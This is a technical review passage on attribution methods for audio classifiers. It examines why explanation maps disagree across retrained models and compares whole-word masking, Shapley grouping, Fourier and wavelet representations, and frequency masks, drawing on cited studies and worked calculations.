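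Nobody appears to have tested the claim about the frozen front end. With the front end frozen, every transformer receives the same input, but each of its 12 layers can change how much the model relies on any part of that input. A direct test would fine-tune wav2vec2-base with several seeds, both with and without freezing the front end, and train the same architecture from random weights on the same recordings. It would also need to check whether masking one model's top-scored positions affects the other models equally, because attribution scores alone cannot show whether the models use different evidence.

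## Whether longer segments restore agreement

Whether scoring longer segments restores agreement between training runs depends on why the runs disagree. If the cause is erratic gradients or sampling errors, longer segments should reduce the disagreement, because many small errors partly cancel. If a recording repeats the same evidence, a longer segment should help only when it covers most of the copies. If the models rely on different words, their scores should still disagree even for whole words.

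An analyst can score a longer segment by adding up the fine scores inside it, which only summarizes the original measurements, or by masking the whole segment at once, which makes a new measurement. Shen and colleagues tried both. Inter-seed agreement (ISA) rose only when they masked whole words, and only for spoken commands.

### What summing does to independent errors

Suppose that $k$ neighbouring positions all have the true score $s$, and that each measured score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The true scores add up to $ks$, but the errors partly cancel and have a total of only about $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$. The ratio of signal to noise is

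$$\frac{ks}{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{k}\,\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

Summing therefore improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Averaging has the same effect, since it divides both parts by $k$.

A word lasting 300 milliseconds covers 15 vectors of the CNN embedding, so averaging over it should improve the ratio of true differences between positions to errors by a factor of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If the two are equal before averaging, ISA should rise from about 0.44 to about 0.8. Yet no combination of method and task exceeded 0.6 for spoken commands after averaging. This is good evidence that independent noise alone does not cause the disagreement.

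The $\sqrt{k}$ rule fails if the errors are correlated or if the evidence fills only part of the segment. When any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$ and only $m$ of the $k$ positions contain evidence, the ratio changes by a factor of

$$\frac{m}{k}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

| Positions with evidence, out of 15 | Correlation between errors | Change in signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
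| 15 | 0 | × 3.9 |
| 15 | 0.3 | × 1.7 |
| 3 | 0 | × 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | × 0.26 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the ratio can improve by a factor of at most 1.8, however long the segment is. "Error" here means anything that differs between training runs. If one model relies more than another on the whole word "bedroom", all 15 errors have the same sign, and summing correctly preserves the difference. The last two rows describe a different problem. If a model recognises "up" mainly from the short burst of the "p", averaging over the word mixes the useful score with 14 others that contain only noise.

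### A tone detector whose gradient cancels

Summing signed gradients can also remove the signal itself, as it did for the detector of a 2,000-hertz tone. A linear detector of a 200-hertz tone, which is at the pitch of a voice, has the weights $w_t = \cos(2\pi t/80)$. These add up to zero over the 320 samples (four cycles) of a 20-millisecond frame, but if the recording contains the tone $x_t = w_t$, gradient times input adds up to 160.

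Now suppose that each training run adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight. The gradients of two runs are still very similar, because the weights range from −1 to 1. Summing cancels the part they share and leaves each run with a random total of about $0.1\sqrt{320}$, or 1.8, so the two runs would rank the frames in unrelated orders. With gradient times input, the error is about 1.3, which is tiny compared with 160.

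Summing the gradients of all 320 samples measures the effect of raising every sample by the same small amount. That would shift the air pressure by a constant, which nobody can hear. Summing the 512 gradients of an embedding vector has a similar flaw, because there may be no sound that raises all 512 values equally.

Cancellation may have affected Saliency in the speech experiment, depending on whether Shen and colleagues used signed or absolute gradients. It is a less convincing explanation for why agreement stayed low for Integrated Gradients, because those scores add up to the change in the output and are therefore suitable for summing.

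### What masking a whole word measures

Masking a word also captures interactions between its parts. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the drops in the output when an analyst masks either half of the word, and $\Delta_{12}$ the drop when both halves are missing. Then

$$\Delta_{12} = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 - I, \qquad I = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1}) - f(x_{\setminus 2}) + f(x_{\setminus 12})$$

where $x_{\setminus 1}$ is the recording without the first half, and so on. If either half of "bedroom" is enough for the model to recognise it, masking one half has no effect and masking both lowers the output by 1. The interaction $I$ is −1, and the sum of the separate effects is zero. If the model needs both halves, each separate effect is 1 and their sum is 2, twice the true effect of losing the word.

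Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions of this kind in a version of wav2vec 2.0. They silenced consecutive acoustic features separately and together, and divided the size of $I$ by the size of the original output. Interactions were stronger near a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than near one between two consonants. One phonetic explanation is that the surrounding consonants shape the sound of a vowel. Effects measured 20 milliseconds at a time are therefore likely to be least additive at transitions between consonants and vowels. Segmenting at word boundaries doesn't solve the problem completely, because a transition can also run from one word into the next, as in "the bedroom".

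Whole words also interact. Pastor and colleagues explain a model's predictions for the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The table shows how much each word contributed to the probability of the three correct answers.

| Answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

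The location scores add up to about 1.4, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1, so the words' effects must overlap. A method that masks one word at a time cannot separate these effects. Pastor and colleagues note that LIME can capture them because it can mask several words at once. The score of 0.260 for "the" is harder to explain by the word's meaning. Perhaps the mask also removed the end of "up", or the model reacted to the sudden silence.

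#### When a sum of Shapley values is enough

A sum of fine scores does include the interactions if the scores are Shapley values, because these average over many combinations of masked parts. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compared the sum of the Shapley values of a group's features with the Shapley value of the group treated as one player. They proved that the two are equal if the groups are statistically independent and the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Independence matters because their method estimates absent features from those that are present. If the analyst always fills gaps with silence, additivity across groups is enough.

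*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) traces the remaining differences to particular interactions. It divides a model's output into effects that need every member of a set and effects that disappear only when the mask hides every member. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the set's members. The paper also proposes a group score that counts only the effects that involve the whole group. In the table, a single effect of 0.6 involves the two halves of "bedroom", the word "heat", or both.

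| Parts involved in the effect | Sum for the two halves | "Bedroom" as one player | Score of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second half and "heat" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both halves and "heat" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Interactions within a word cause no discrepancy. If summed Shapley values disagreed between training runs while whole-word scores agreed, missing interactions within words would be an unlikely cause, and sampling error a more likely one. Shen and colleagues did not test Shapley values. The main practical advantage of grouping is that it reduces the number of subsets, which halves with each player removed. Combining 50 features into five groups cuts the number by a factor of $2^{45}$, about 35 trillion.

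*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) raises a stronger objection to fine scores. It proves that, for functions that multiply features together, no set of single-feature scores can match the effects of adding or removing every possible subset. It also reports that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. Scoring suitable groups of features instead reduces the error to zero.

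This growth is less serious for audio than it sounds, because the total covers all subsets, and their number doubles with every added feature. If a function outputs 1 only when all $d$ features are present, and each feature gets a score of $2/d$, the average error over all subsets is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, which falls as $d$ grows. The scores work well for removing about half of the features but badly for removing just one. Removing one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, while its score predicts a drop of only $2/d$.

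#### What the result for spoken commands supports

Interactions within words could explain why masking words worked where averaging failed. If a model can recognise "bedroom" from any large part of the word, masking 10 or 20 milliseconds changes its output very little, and small differences between training runs determine the ranking. Masking the whole word removes all of that evidence at once. Sampling error cannot be the whole explanation, because feature ablation uses no random masks. Masking words also creates far fewer abrupt edges than masking many short segments, so the model may have responded less to the fill, which could also have helped.

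For gender and speaker identity, a mask would have to cover most of the speech to remove the voice, so the result would show almost nothing about where the evidence was. Shen and colleagues conclude that standard methods suit speech tasks that resemble text tasks, in which the answer depends on particular words.

### Segments chosen by their content

Phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words, are also natural units of speech. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested LIME on them using TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which linguists marked the start and end of every phoneme. For one sentence read by each of 630 speakers, they took each phoneme in a recogniser's output and ranked the segments of the recording by their effect on it. They then checked whether the top segments included the place where the linguists had marked that phoneme.

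| Where LIME placed its masks | Segments | Top segment correct | Top three include the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the sentence | marked phonemes | 40% | 62% |
| Within a sliding window | marked phonemes | 49% | 76% |
| Within a sliding window | equal lengths of 70 ms | 86% | 96% |

The window improved the results without making the segments longer. It leaves distant sounds unmasked. Masking those sounds can change the output for reasons unrelated to the phoneme, which adds error to every coefficient.

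The further gain from equal segments is harder to interpret. The marked phonemes lasted 78 milliseconds on average, so length can hardly explain it. Wu and colleagues suspect the gain comes from their scoring rule, because a marked phoneme often overlapped two of the equal segments and finding either one counted as correct. This raised the top-three score of a random ranking only slightly, from 9% to 12%, but a method that already points near the phoneme benefits more from having two correct segments. The test also measured whether LIME pointed to the expected place, not whether two training runs agreed.

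Still, the result raises a doubt about the speech experiment, because masking words changed both the length of the segments and their alignment with the content. Masking segments of the same length that begin and end mid-word would separate the two effects. If agreement were equally high, words would have no advantage over other segments of that length.

#### Averages over phonemes

In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) returned to combining fine scores. They trained a detector of computer-generated speech, computed Grad-CAM scores over time, and averaged them within each phoneme. The evaluation set had 680,774 recordings, including speech from 16 generation systems. The choice of system explained about 13.5% of the variation in scores for the vowel in "go", 11.5% for the vowel in "bed" and 10.1% for "s".

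Averaged scores can therefore show consistent patterns across a large collection, even if the scores for a single recording are too noisy to use. But Taylor and colleagues did not test whether a retrained detector would show the same patterns. Their scores for pauses also varied strongly between systems. Pastor and colleagues leave pauses out because they assume pauses do not affect the classification of spoken commands. Leaving them out when explaining a detector of computer-generated speech could discard some of the best evidence.

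#### Regions of a spectrogram

On a spectrogram, a segment can also follow the shape of a sound. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, group neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, at three different sizes. Their method masks random sets of patches and compares the model's output probabilities with those for the intact recording. If $r_i$ is the change caused by mask $i$, and $M_{i,c}$ is 0 when that mask covers cell $c$ and 1 otherwise, the score of the cell is

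$$S_c = \frac{\sum_i r_i(1-M_{i,c})}{\sum_i (1-M_{i,c})}$$

A cell's score is the average change over all the masks that covered it. Because the method masks several patches at once, the score reflects interactions within and between patches.

Fucci and colleagues divide longer recordings into more patches, up to a maximum they set to limit the number of masks. Once a recording reaches that maximum, extra length makes the patches larger. The same vowel can therefore get a finer-grained score in a short recording than in a long one, which matters when comparing agreement across recordings.

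Good segments do not help much if the score measures the wrong change. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, used these patches to study why a speech translation model chose a feminine word over its masculine form, or the reverse. The usual score subtracts the change in the alternative's probability from the change in the chosen word's. They replaced it with

$$\frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(a)} - \frac{\tilde p(t)}{\tilde p(t)+\tilde p(a)}$$

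where $t$ is the chosen word, $a$ is the alternative, and $\tilde p$ is a probability after masking. Suppose masking a patch halves both probabilities, from 0.6 to 0.3 for the feminine form and from 0.001 to 0.0005 for the masculine one. The usual score is 0.2995, as if the patch were important for gender. The new score is zero, because the balance between the forms has not changed.

For translations into French, maps from the usual score had a correlation of 0.93 with maps that ignored the alternative word, while maps from the new score had a correlation of only 0.33. Among cases in which the model still produced one of the two words, masking the top 5% of features then changed more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine ones. Changes from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because the model uses masculine forms by default.

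In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a later study with the same method, masking 1% to 20% of the features changed the grammatical gender in 37% to 47% of examples. In those examples, the more accurate model relied on first-person pronouns such as "I" to connect the gendered word with the speaker, and on vocal cues spread across frequencies.

So the evidence for gender is not always spread evenly over time, and masking the right word might give stable scores even for a property of the voice. However, the analysis mainly covered examples in which a small mask had changed the result, which favours cases with concentrated evidence and leaves out many in which the evidence may be redundant. Translation also encourages the model to use pronouns in a way that plain gender classification does not.

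### Sentences and words in text models

Text models allow a clearer comparison of short and long segments. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models true-or-false questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence or one word at a time and measured how much each deletion shifted the model between the two answers. The table shows the median squared correlation between two models' shifts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

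| What they compared | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before any deletion | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effects of deletions, all pairs of models | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Effects of deletions, pairs of open models | 0.399 | 0.165 |

The models agreed much more on sentences than on single words. Random measurement error does not explain the gap, because the open models gave identical results on every repeated run. The models differed in how they responded to the loss of a word. The effects were so small that minor differences between models outweighed them, which is what Shen and colleagues' proposal requires for speech.

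These models differed in size, training data and developer, so they should disagree more than nine training runs of one speech model. The study also does not show whether joint deletion was necessary. One test would be to add up the word effects within each sentence and compare the sums between models. If the sums agreed as well as the sentence effects did, the main problem would be independent differences between words; otherwise, interactions or correlated differences would be more likely.

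### Correcting for fewer ways to disagree

Longer segments can raise agreement simply because there are fewer of them. If two models each select three segments at random, they share 30% of them on average when there are 10 segments and 1% when there are 300. Kuncheva's correction for chance also works here. For a recording with $n$ segments and $k$ in the top set, it gives

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

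An overlap of 0.65 with 10 segments and an overlap of 0.50 with 300 segments both give a corrected value of about 0.5, so the longer segments would not have improved agreement.

ISA avoids most of this problem because its top set is always 20% of the positions. Rounding still matters for short commands. If the top set must contain at least one word, the chance level is 0.2 for five words but 0.33 for three. An analyst should therefore apply the correction to each recording before averaging, or shuffle the scores within each recording. But the effect of rounding is too small to explain the large improvement on spoken commands.

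A random shuffle can still set the baseline too low. Many commands begin with a verb, so two models might agree on the first word of an "increase" command even if neither responded to the details of the recording. Chlenski and colleagues handled a similar problem by shuffling scores only between segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This left a squared correlation of 0.175, compared with zero after an unrestricted shuffle. Most of that correlation came from deleting the question itself. For sentences in the passage, the baseline was 0.017 and the observed agreement was 0.404, so the models agreed about the content.

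The same idea would work for speech. An analyst could exchange scores between commands with the same number of words and the same correct answer. If the real overlap were 0.8 and the exchanged scores overlapped by 0.6, the corrected agreement would be

$$\frac{0.8-0.6}{1-0.6} = 0.5$$

No correction can recover differences inside a segment. One model might recognise "bedroom" from its first syllable and another from its second, yet the attribution method would give the whole word the highest score for both. If the entire recording is one segment, all models must agree about where the evidence is. An engineer can accept this loss of detail when checking only whether a classifier uses the right word, but not when they suspect that it relies on a click at the start of that word.

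## Whether another input representation helps

Longer segments make each scored unit bigger, but time may be the wrong way to divide the input. If a model detects a pitch that lasts for the whole recording, as the linear tone detector does, the frequency matters but no moment matters more than any other. A map over 48,000 samples has to divide the credit among samples of nearly equal importance, whereas a map over frequencies could assign it to a single frequency.

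### A transform placed before the model

Any recording is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the recording contains. More generally, let $z$ be the coefficients that an invertible linear transform computes from the waveform $x$, and let $S$ be the inverse transform, so that $x = Sz$. An analyst who wants attribution scores for $z$ can place $S$ in front of the trained model $f$ and explain $f(Sz)$ instead of $f(x)$. The model needs no retraining because it still receives the original recording.

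Any attribution method can then score the coefficients. A perturbation-based method masks some of them and converts the rest back into a waveform. A gradient-based method uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \sum_n \frac{\partial x_n}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n} = \sum_n S_{nk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}$$

$S_{nk}$ is the value of wave $k$ at sample $n$, so the new gradient measures the effect of adding a little more of that wave throughout the recording. This is a more natural change than altering one sample while its neighbours stay fixed.

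Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, call the added step a virtual inspection layer. They mainly use it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs only the scores $R_n$ that it has already computed for the samples:

$$R_k = z_k\sum_n S_{nk}\,\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

Each sample's relevance goes to the waves in proportion to what they contribute to that sample. The contributions add up to $x_n$, so the total relevance stays the same. In practice, a small constant prevents division by values near zero.

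The method requires an invertible transform. A mel spectrogram merges frequencies and discards phase, so it has no exact inverse.

### Relevance on the right frequencies

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the idea on artificial signals, each 2,560 samples long and made by adding waves and random noise. A small network classified which of four target frequencies each signal contained. It was right more than 99% of the time, so a correct explanation would almost certainly point to the target frequencies in the signal. In an example with all four, the scores for the waveform samples were spread fairly evenly over the signal, while the scores for the frequencies were high at the four targets.

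The next table shows the share of positive relevance that fell on the correct frequencies. LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave equal results because the network was nearly linear. For the last three rows, the researchers cut the signal into windows and scored the frequencies in each window separately.

| Representation | LRP and equivalents, weak noise | Plain gradient, weak noise | LRP and equivalents, strong noise | Plain gradient, strong noise |
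|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the whole signal | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Windows of half the signal | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Short windows make nearby frequencies hard to tell apart. The lowest target frequency completes five cycles in the whole signal but only half a cycle in a window a tenth as long. Speech spectrograms have the same limitation, since a 25-millisecond frame can separate two frequencies only if they are at least about 40 hertz apart.

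On real speech, the advantage is less clear. Vielhaben and colleagues used AudioMNIST, which contains recordings of 60 people speaking digits, and measured the entropy of each map, which is low when a few positions have most of the relevance. For LRP, entropy was 6.00 over frequencies, 6.69 over samples and 7.26 over time and frequency together. But a waveform of 8,000 samples has only 4,001 distinct frequencies, and halving the number of positions can lower the entropy by up to 0.69, the full difference between samples and frequencies, without making a map more selective. The plain gradient had its lowest entropy, 6.13, on the waveform.

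A model trained on recordings in which only the spoken zeros had added noise shows the practical benefit more clearly. It learned to use the noise as a shortcut and classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero. Its waveform map differed visibly from a normal model's only before and after the word, where some relevance fell on stretches without speech. In its frequency map, relevance was concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was. An engineer checking whether a model relies on background hum would find the frequency map much easier to interpret.

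### Training on another representation

Researchers can score a waveform model's frequencies without changing the model, but a new model trained on spectrograms may rely on different features of the sound. In *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023) trained one convolutional network on waveforms and another on mel spectrograms to recognise ten types of city sound. The networks had similar test accuracies, at 54.9% and 53.5%. The researchers converted the waveform model's LRP scores to the mel scale to compare them with the spectrogram model's scores.

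The most relevant frequency for car horns was 791 hertz in the waveform model and 201 hertz in the spectrogram model. For drilling, the frequencies were 1,414 and 528 hertz, respectively. The models also reacted differently to altered recordings, which suggests that they relied on different evidence. Removing low frequencies lowered the waveform model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and the spectrogram model's by 18.2. Changing the pitch of sirens by seven semitones lowered accuracy by 9.7 and 25.0 points, respectively.

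The networks also differed in design, and the spectrogram model had about 13 times as many parameters, so the input was not the only possible cause. Vielhaben and colleagues made a closer comparison using two models with the same architecture that classified speakers' sex, one from the waveform and one from the strength of each frequency. The average correlation between the two models' frequency maps was only 0.43. The waveform model used the pitch of the voice and one or two of its overtones, while the other model relied mostly on the pitch.

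### Wavelets

A Fourier coefficient describes a wave that lasts for the whole recording, so it cannot show when a dog barked. A wavelet is a short pulse, and its coefficient measures how strongly the recording matches that pulse at a particular time and scale. Shorter pulses capture clicks and other rapid changes, and longer ones capture slower variation.

In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) use the chain rule to compute gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients, and combine this with either SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They tested both versions on 400 recordings of everyday sounds from ESC-50. The "insertion" and "deletion" columns give the average probability of the correct class as the highest-scored parts are added or removed, respectively. The last column gives the share of recordings that kept their predicted class when only the highlighted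 part remained.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Class kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.267 | 0.047 | 22% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.251 | 0.067 | 18% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.274 | 0.201 | 52% |
| Wavelets with Integrated Gradients | 0.436 | 0.260 | 65% |
| Wavelets with SmoothGrad | 0.449 | 0.252 | 72% |
| Mel spectrogram with their SmoothGrad variant | 0.169 | 0.159 | 12% |

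The wavelet maps were best at finding parts of the audio that were enough for recognition, but removing those parts harmed recognition less than removing the parts any other method chose. Redundant evidence, such as a bark that occurs three times, could explain both results.

The paper defines faithfulness as insertion minus deletion. The figures in the table give 0.220 for Integrated Gradients (the paper prints 0.264) and 0.197 for the better wavelet method. On a second collection, of city recordings, both wavelet methods scored about −0.08, compared with 0.151 for Integrated Gradients.

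Kasmi and colleagues also added white noise as loud as the recordings. The insertion score for wavelets with SmoothGrad hardly changed, going from 0.449 to 0.452. This is encouraging, but an average over 400 recordings can stay the same even if the noise changes which coefficients the method highlights in each recording.

### Random masks over frequencies

The virtual inspection layer was first used mainly with gradients and LRP. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, apply random masks to the frequencies instead. Each of $N$ masks keeps a frequency with probability $p$, usually one half, and the method converts what remains back into a waveform. The score of frequency $k$ is

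$$R_k = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_{i,k}\,f(x_{M_i})$$

where $M_{i,k}$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps the frequency and 0 otherwise. This estimates the average output when the frequency is present. A frequency with no influence therefore gets the average output over all masks instead of zero, and sampling error makes that value fluctuate from one irrelevant frequency to the next.

On the four-frequency task, FreqRISE's highest-scored frequencies matched the correct ones in 100% of cases when the model was trained on very noisy signals, compared with 64% for LRP and 52% for Integrated Gradients. When the model was trained on nearly clean signals, all three methods scored at least 99%.

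FreqRISE used 3,000 masks for the artificial signals and 10,000 for AudioMNIST. Brüsch and colleagues report that fewer masks were enough to find the relevant parts of a spoken digit, but that identifying the irrelevant parts took more. Two runs with few masks might therefore identify the same frequencies as most important and still have low inter-seed agreement (ISA), because their results differ for most of the other frequencies.

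The maps also needed cleaning up. For the artificial signals, the researchers set the lowest 99.7% of scores to zero, which leaves about four of the 1,281 frequencies. These signals contain at most four targets, but an analyst with a real recording doesn't know how many frequencies to keep.

In the AudioMNIST results, which representation worked best depended on the task. Each figure is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as the most relevant features are removed, so lower is better.

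| Task and method | Time | Frequency | Time and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, Integrated Gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 |
| Digit, LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| Digit, random masks | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Gender, Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Gender, LRP | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Gender, random masks | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

Random masks performed much better on digits when they covered time and frequency together. The representation made much less difference for gender, even though gender should depend on pitch and so suit frequency maps particularly well. Comparisons between columns also need caution because, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out, removing samples and removing frequencies create different artefacts, and the model responds to those as well as to the missing evidence.

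### Learned masks and filter banks

Setting frequencies to zero is another choice of fill, and it has its own side effects. In *FLEXtime*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) kept only the frequencies from 124 to 130 hertz in a recording of a man saying "one". The abrupt cutoff produced oscillations in the first third of a second that a smoother filter did not. A model could respond to these artefacts as it does to silence or noise in the gaps between segments.

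FLEXtime uses a bank of smooth filters instead, each of which passes one band of frequencies. It needs no random masks. If $h_l * x$ is the sound that passes filter $l$, the method learns a weight $m_l$ between 0 and 1 for each of $L$ bands by minimising

$$D\big(f(x), f(x_m)\big) + \lambda\max\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_l m_l - r,\; 0\Big), \qquad x_m = \sum_l m_l\,(h_l * x)$$

The first term penalises changes in the prediction. The second penalises keeping more than a chosen fraction $r$ of the bands, usually 5% to 15%.

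Brüsch and colleagues then kept only the top-scored 10% of frequencies. For spoken digits, the average probability of the correct class was 0.907 with FLEXtime, 0.858 with FreqRISE, 0.604 with Integrated Gradients and 0.207 with randomly chosen frequencies. For speaker gender, it was between 0.968 and 0.970 with all three attribution methods and 0.606 with randomly chosen frequencies.

They also measured how much the maps changed when they added faint noise to the recording, relative to the change in the model's output. For gender, FLEXtime had the best score (11.9 on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better) and FreqRISE the worst (19.1). For digits, the plain gradient scored 8.9, FLEXtime 9.3 and FreqRISE 10.7, and the differences were within the margin of error.

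In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (September 2026), Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues extended learned masks to spectrograms and wavelets. They criticise FreqRISE for needing many samples and for producing maps that are often noisy and need further processing. Their method, XACT, did slightly better than FreqRISE at finding the two tones of a telephone key among distracting tones. The two highest-scored positions were correct 97% of the time for XACT, 93% for FreqRISE and 84% for LRP.

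Faint noise gave a different ranking. The table shows the same kind of stability score on AudioMNIST, again with lower values better.

| Method | Spectrogram | Continuous wavelets | Discrete wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| FreqRISE | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| XACT | 9.1 | 14.7 | 12.8 |

The transform made little difference for LRP and FreqRISE, and only XACT depended strongly on it. LRP was the most stable method with every transform.

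Frehr and colleagues also tried to keep relevance out of parts of the map where the recording had almost no energy. This made the maps more concentrated in nearly every case, but less stable under noise in 17 of 18 combinations of method, transform and dataset. A sharp cutoff can reduce stability because a little noise moves some coefficients across the threshold, making their scores jump to or from zero.

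Learned masks may also be unstable between runs. If a model can recognise a voice from either of two frequency bands, a mask that keeps either band satisfies the objective equally well. XACT starts from a random mask, so two runs on the same model could keep different bands. Frehr and colleagues did not report how similar the masks were across repeated runs.

### Why a clearer map may not be more repeatable

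The speech experiment directly tested whether a better representation helps, by placing an inverse transform before each model so that spectrograms could be scored. Shen and colleagues found that the choice of method generally affected ISA more than the choice of input. This is compatible with the clearer maps in the other studies, because ISA measures whether two maps rank the same positions highest, not how concentrated the scores are within one map.

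A calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose two training runs both detect the same tone in a three-second recording, so their waveform gradients share a wave that is spread over 48,000 samples. Scale this wave to length 1, so that its typical value at one sample is 1/219, or 0.0046. Each run adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every sample. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is then

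$$\frac{1}{1 + 48{,}000 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.17$$

A Fourier transform scaled to preserve lengths also preserves the angles between vectors, so the similarity is still 0.17 over frequencies. The transform removes none of the error, but it collects the shared wave into one coefficient of size 1, while the error in each coefficient still has a standard deviation of 0.01. Both frequency maps therefore have the same single visible peak.

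ISA would not reflect this improvement. On the waveform, the two top sets overlap by about 0.27. Over frequencies, each top 20% contains the shared peak and 9,599 coefficients that rank there only because of errors, so ISA is 0.20, the value expected by chance. If each top set contained only one coefficient, ISA would be 1. The fixed 20% cutoff may be one reason that Shen and colleagues saw so little benefit from spectrograms.

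They also tested a weaker version of the idea by using spectrograms instead of a transform of the whole recording. A steady pitch appears in nearly every frame of a spectrogram, so the method still has to divide the credit for it among those frames. The most direct test for gender would score each frequency once for the entire recording.

Scoring frequencies over the whole recording would not guarantee agreement either, because frequencies can also be redundant. A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz has overtones at 400, 600 and 800 hertz, and the spacing of any neighbouring pair reveals the pitch. If one model relies on the lower overtones and another on the higher ones, their frequency maps can both be highly concentrated but share no peak. The same two models' scores might agree well if they were totalled at each moment, since both would highlight the vowels. Even for a single model, the peak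 can depend on the attribution method. For one male speaker in the FreqRISE study, random masking gave the most relevance to the pitch itself, whereas LRP gave the most to an overtone.

A classifier's decision can also depend on very few frequencies. Kelly and Chockler found that altering a single frequency was often enough to change an audio classifier's answer. If the decisive frequency differs between two training runs, highly concentrated attribution maps from those runs will peak at different frequencies.

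High agreement over frequencies would also need checking, because some of it could come from the recording or the general design of the network. With Integrated Gradients and a silent baseline, strong frequencies tend to score highly in every run, just as loud samples do on a waveform. Similarly, when Kasmi and colleagues reset the layers of an image classifier to their untrained values, the wavelet maps from Integrated Gradients changed less than those from SmoothGrad. They attribute this to a preference for coarse patterns that even random networks have. In the study of city sounds, the spectrogram model's maps were almost as similar between classes (0.584 on average) as within a class (0.593). Two training runs of that model could therefore produce similar maps that reveal very little about why it chose a particular sound.

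The next table shows which properties these studies measured. "Known answer" means the researchers knew which features mattered because they built the signals.

| Study | Known answer | Faithfulness | Concentration | Change under faint noise | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vielhaben and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Frommholz and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no |
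| Kasmi and colleagues, audio tests | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Brüsch and colleagues, FreqRISE | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Brüsch and colleagues, FLEXtime | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Frehr and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shen and colleagues | no | no | no | no | yes |

Frommholz and colleagues compared the maps of two different models, which shows how the models differ but not whether the maps are repeatable. The FLEXtime study came closest to testing retrained models. It trained four models to classify gender and five to classify digits, each on a different split of AudioMNIST, but it averaged their results and did not compare their maps for the same recording.

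## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict low agreement between training runs, so repeating the speech experiment on another model would not help distinguish them. A more useful experiment changes one thing at a time and tests a result that the explanations predict differently. The table lists seven such tests, with a column for each explanation showing the result to expect if it were the only cause. Several causes probably combine, since redundant evidence makes every other error matter more.

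| Test | Noisy gradients | Redundant features | Poorly estimated or contaminated perturbation effects | Models rely on different features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the method on one fixed model | Saliency and Integrated Gradients do not change | No change unless the method samples | LIME and sampled Shapley values change | No change |
| Use more samples | Only SmoothGrad becomes steadier | Reruns agree, but only after very many samples | Sampling error disappears, the fill's effect stays | Reruns agree, models still do not |
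| Change the fill | No effect on Saliency | Nearly equal segments trade places | Rankings change however many masks there are | Each model keeps its own ranking |
| Add faint natural noise | Scores change sharply while the output stays the same | Nearly equal segments trade places | Little change if the masks stay the same | Little change |
| Retrain with a new seed | Gradient scores change, effects of masking do not | Agreement is low only where evidence repeats | No more change than in reruns, unless models respond differently to the fill | Every accurate method gives new scores |
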